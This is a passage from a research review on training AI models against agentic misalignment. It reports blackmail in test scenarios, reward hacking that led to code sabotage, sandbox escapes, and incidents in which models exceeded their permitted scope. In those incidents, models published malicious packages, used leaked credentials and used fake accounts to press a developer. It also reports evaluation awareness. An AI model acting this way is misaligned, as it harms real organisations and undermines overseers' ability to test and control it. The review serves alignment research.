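Next, they added an instruction to the system prompt while generating the example answers, then deleted it before training. The most effective instruction told the model to admit uncertainty, work openly within established rules and leave final decisions to people. The assistant still made the right choice in these transcripts, but it now tended to explain which obligations it was weighing. These explanations were part of the visible answer because the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning mode.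 Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%.

Their most efficient dataset consisted of chats in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice, and it included no autonomous work. In one chat, a user responsible for a power grid's security wants to let automated defences act more widely without human approval. The assistant goes through the risks but declines to pick a number, since the decision belongs to the people who run the grid. After drafting each reply, Claude rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values and character it wants Claude to have.

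| Training examples for Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, right conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, right conduct with reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice chats, without the final rewriting | not stated | 19% |
| Advice chats, complete | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

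The advice chats matched the largest test-like set with about one twenty-eighth as much text, but they barely helped without the final rewriting of the replies.

These figures don't refute the prediction that practising an action helps. Before their final rewriting, the advice replies also came from a model with a helpful instruction in its prompt. Training on them left the rate at 19%, while training on test-like examples made in a similar way lowered it to 3%. So practice may have helped when the explanations were worse. The comparison is rough, because the test-like set was probably much larger and the instructions differed.

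### Why it matters that advice changed actions

In the advice chats, the model only writes a reply about someone else's problem, whereas in the tests it faces the problem itself, discovers the opportunity for harm while working, and acts through tools. In other models, refusing in text carried over only partly to tool calls, so it is surprising that training on advice chats changed Claude's conduct this much.

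One plausible reason is that a model can learn to refuse based on what a harmful request looks like, whereas an explanation of why blackmail is wrong applies whenever the model considers blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues found some sign of this in the model's answers. Before the training, the model called blackmail a grey area and argued that its main goal justified it. Afterwards, it listed its options, rejected the threat as a violation of privacy and accepted that the company had the right to replace the model. But the model's written reasons may not show what determined its choice, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully explain several of their results.

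The result is also useful in practice because nobody can list every situation an autonomous model will meet. Developers can use tests to find out whether safety training worked only if they haven't trained the model on those tests or close copies of them. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. The experimental models followed the same pattern on a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice did best overall, ahead of those trained on either set of test-like scenarios.

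### Documents, stories and tools that nobody needs

If models fall back on tendencies from pretraining, a developer can also try to change those tendencies. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents that discuss its constitution, and trained models on them much as in pretraining. They added about 12,000 stories in which an AI handles difficult situations calmly and the narration explains its motives. Training on a large collection of these documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than in the earlier experiments because this experiment used a different model and a single test.

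Unlike extinction, this training could change the older tendency itself, which might make the result depend less on context. The effect persisted through later ordinary chat training and then reinforcement learning, and the combination worked better than reinforcement learning from an ordinary starting point.

The models learned the facts of the constitution less well when the researchers turned the same documents into questions and answers, though the difference was smaller for open-ended questions about values. The models still did not fully adopt what they had learned, as they gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This gap remained in Opus 4.5.

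A simpler change was to make chat training look more like agentic work. The researchers added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts to existing training chats that contained a harmful request. The user's request stayed the same, and the tools didn't help answer it. The model then improved faster on the honeypot tests. Kutasov and colleagues call the gain "small but significant" in their results, although their introduction describes a substantial reduction.

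This is a better test of variety than the experiments with many languages, because the versions of the training used the same core requests. The result fits the finding that extinction in several contexts carries over better to new ones. But a chat with tool definitions also resembles the agentic tests more closely than a plain chat, so the similarity could have helped instead of the variety. The researchers also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

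### Teaching the reasons before the examples

Examples of good conduct may not be enough to train a model, because two models can generalise differently from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents explaining why an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. The first copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on the same chats, in which an assistant expressed the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

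The same set of examples can fit several general rules, so a model may learn a different rule from the one its developer intended. Li and colleagues address this with model spec midtraining. Between pretraining and safety training, they train the model on documents about its model spec, which is the developer's account of how the model should behave and why.

They tested this on two Qwen models with a version of the fictional company test. The safety training consisted only of single chat exchanges without tools.

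| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before midtraining and safety chats | 68% | 54% |
| Safety chats with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then safety chats | 5% | 7% |

Training on chats alone carried over poorly in Qwen2.5 and fairly well in Qwen3. When training on the documents came first, it carried over well in both. The documents also reduced the number of chat examples needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of chat. But the documents may not be essential when chat examples are plentiful, since Qwen3 came close to zero harmful choices without them when trained on many more chats that included written-out reasoning.

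Li and colleagues then compared three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the reasons for them, and the last divided them into many detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced misalignment, so a developer without good explanations could still gain something from more detailed rules. But explaining the reasons did more than adding subrules to prevent models from reinterpreting their own safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5 this happened 20% of the time with rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. In Qwen3 the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

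### Chat training that repaired only chat

MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic and Redwood Research found a sharper split between chat and agentic behaviour in a 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The study concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training in a way its developers did not intend. The commentary *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* describes how the researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and consider harmful goals. When the researchers let it work on the code for their own project, it tried to sabotage the code.

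The researchers then applied ordinary safety training with chat prompts. The model behaved well in chat tests afterwards, but its misconduct persisted in agentic tasks, a pattern called context-dependent misalignment. Anyone who tested the model only in chat would have thought the training had worked.

More diverse safety training did help, as the prediction about several contexts implies, and so did preventing the cheating. A third remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable there. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to the other misconduct.

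In this case, the bad tendency came from reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A model can therefore behave well in chat and badly with tools without falling back on anything it learned in pretraining. This makes Claude 4's behaviour alone weaker evidence that its harmful choices came from a return to pretraining tendencies, though they may still have.

The failure of chat training here is harder to explain given that advice chats worked so well on Sonnet 4. One possible explanation is that ordinary safety chats mostly teach a model how to respond to harmful requests, while the advice chats taught reasons for behaving well. Training had also rewarded this model for cheating in coding tasks, which may have made the misconduct harder to remove from agentic work. Using the advice chats to train a model that had learned to cheat would help distinguish between these explanations.

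The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tried to reproduce the basic finding without Anthropic's training tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports some misalignment, but a commenter pointed out that the rates were low on all but one test and the margins of error fairly wide. Average misalignment was highest with the prompt that invited the model to cheat, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's result. The link between cheating and wider misconduct may therefore vary with the model and the tasks.

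### One developer and a few scenarios

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with its Sonnet and Haiku models and warn that other developers may get different results. Li and colleagues used models from outside the company, but did the work through Anthropic's fellowship programme with its staff as advisers.

Opus 4.5 never made the harmful choice in the agentic misalignment tests, but those tests cover only a handful of invented situations. A model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 finished pretraining before Anthropic published its account of the blackmail test, so they can't have read about it, but later models might have.

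### Real incidents that the audits had not foreseen

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows the limits of these tests. It examines four cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking exercises that Anthropic ran before releasing its models. The instructions said there was no internet connection, but an error in the setup had left one open.

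In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had the task of breaking into a fictional company and decided to publish a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 then used to enter a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation.

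In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described the first three cases the company had found. Anthropic then took the models' stated beliefs largely at face value and saw the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence by itself, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly reached that conclusion after only about one in 100 of its actions.

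Anthropic also replayed the incident from two points with altered evidence. At one point, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real, from about 11% to 88%, but the model kept attacking at much the same rate. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to publish it.

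A reminder worked better, at least briefly. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then measured how often Mythos 5 stopped:

| Model's own turns between the reminder and the decision | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

This partly supports the reminder prediction, but the message stated a prohibition, so it may have worked as a new instruction rather than a reminder. The rapid decline is a practical problem because the runs in these incidents involved hundreds or thousands of actions.

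Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour depended more on whether it had permission than on whether the target seemed real. It recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it engaged with the real system about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the business was real barely changed this rate (67%), but a notice on the system forbidding access lowered it to 23%, and a stronger message from the operator lowered it to zero.

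### What the training had left out

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's audits had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. The company later built simulated exercises of this kind, along with coding tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

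| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Newer models attempted far fewer escapes but didn't improve steadily in the hacking exercise, where Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 but somewhat worse than Opus 4.6. An automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour in these tests, so the rates don't estimate how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

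In every harmful run of the hacking exercise that Anthropic examined closely from the three newest models, the model had treated at least part of the situation as fake. The result is hard to interpret because the model was right. Anthropic suggests that because many training environments are simulations, models may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. If so, their caution has come to depend on believing that the consequences are real, and a model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation can do serious damage.

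A choice about training partly explains Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic had prepared some training environments that teach a model to respect boundaries. In one type, the task is impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and one without. It released the version without them because employees found it more usable and it scored only slightly worse in the alignment tests of the time. Anthropic now calls leaving the environments out a mistake.

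To check the effect of these environments, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its reinforcement learning and continued the training with more of them. This copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, while the released model averaged 4.1. The result supports the case for practising restraint in agentic tasks, though the score measures biased reasoning and not harmful actions.

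Reward hacking may also have contributed. Anthropic recreated a simplified version of an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. None of the released Anthropic models tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs.

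The incidents led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

### Newer models and the suspicion of a test

In another incident, during the UK AISI's own testing, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and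 the UK AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the difference.

This awareness of being tested is becoming more common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic searched the models' internal activations for signs that they were treating a situation as a test and letting this shape their choices. It found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The card gives little indication of how much the awareness changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk of misalignment remains low.

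A model that behaves well in chat may still fail to refuse harmful requests in agentic work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 in ordinary safety tests. But when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. It also helped most often with legitimate security work, so some of the drop may be a side effect of reducing over-refusal.

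The newest test of sandbox escapes uses routine tasks instead of hacking exercises. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, placed Claude models in deliberately weakened sandboxes where something outside the sandbox would help them finish the task. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that the newer models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%.
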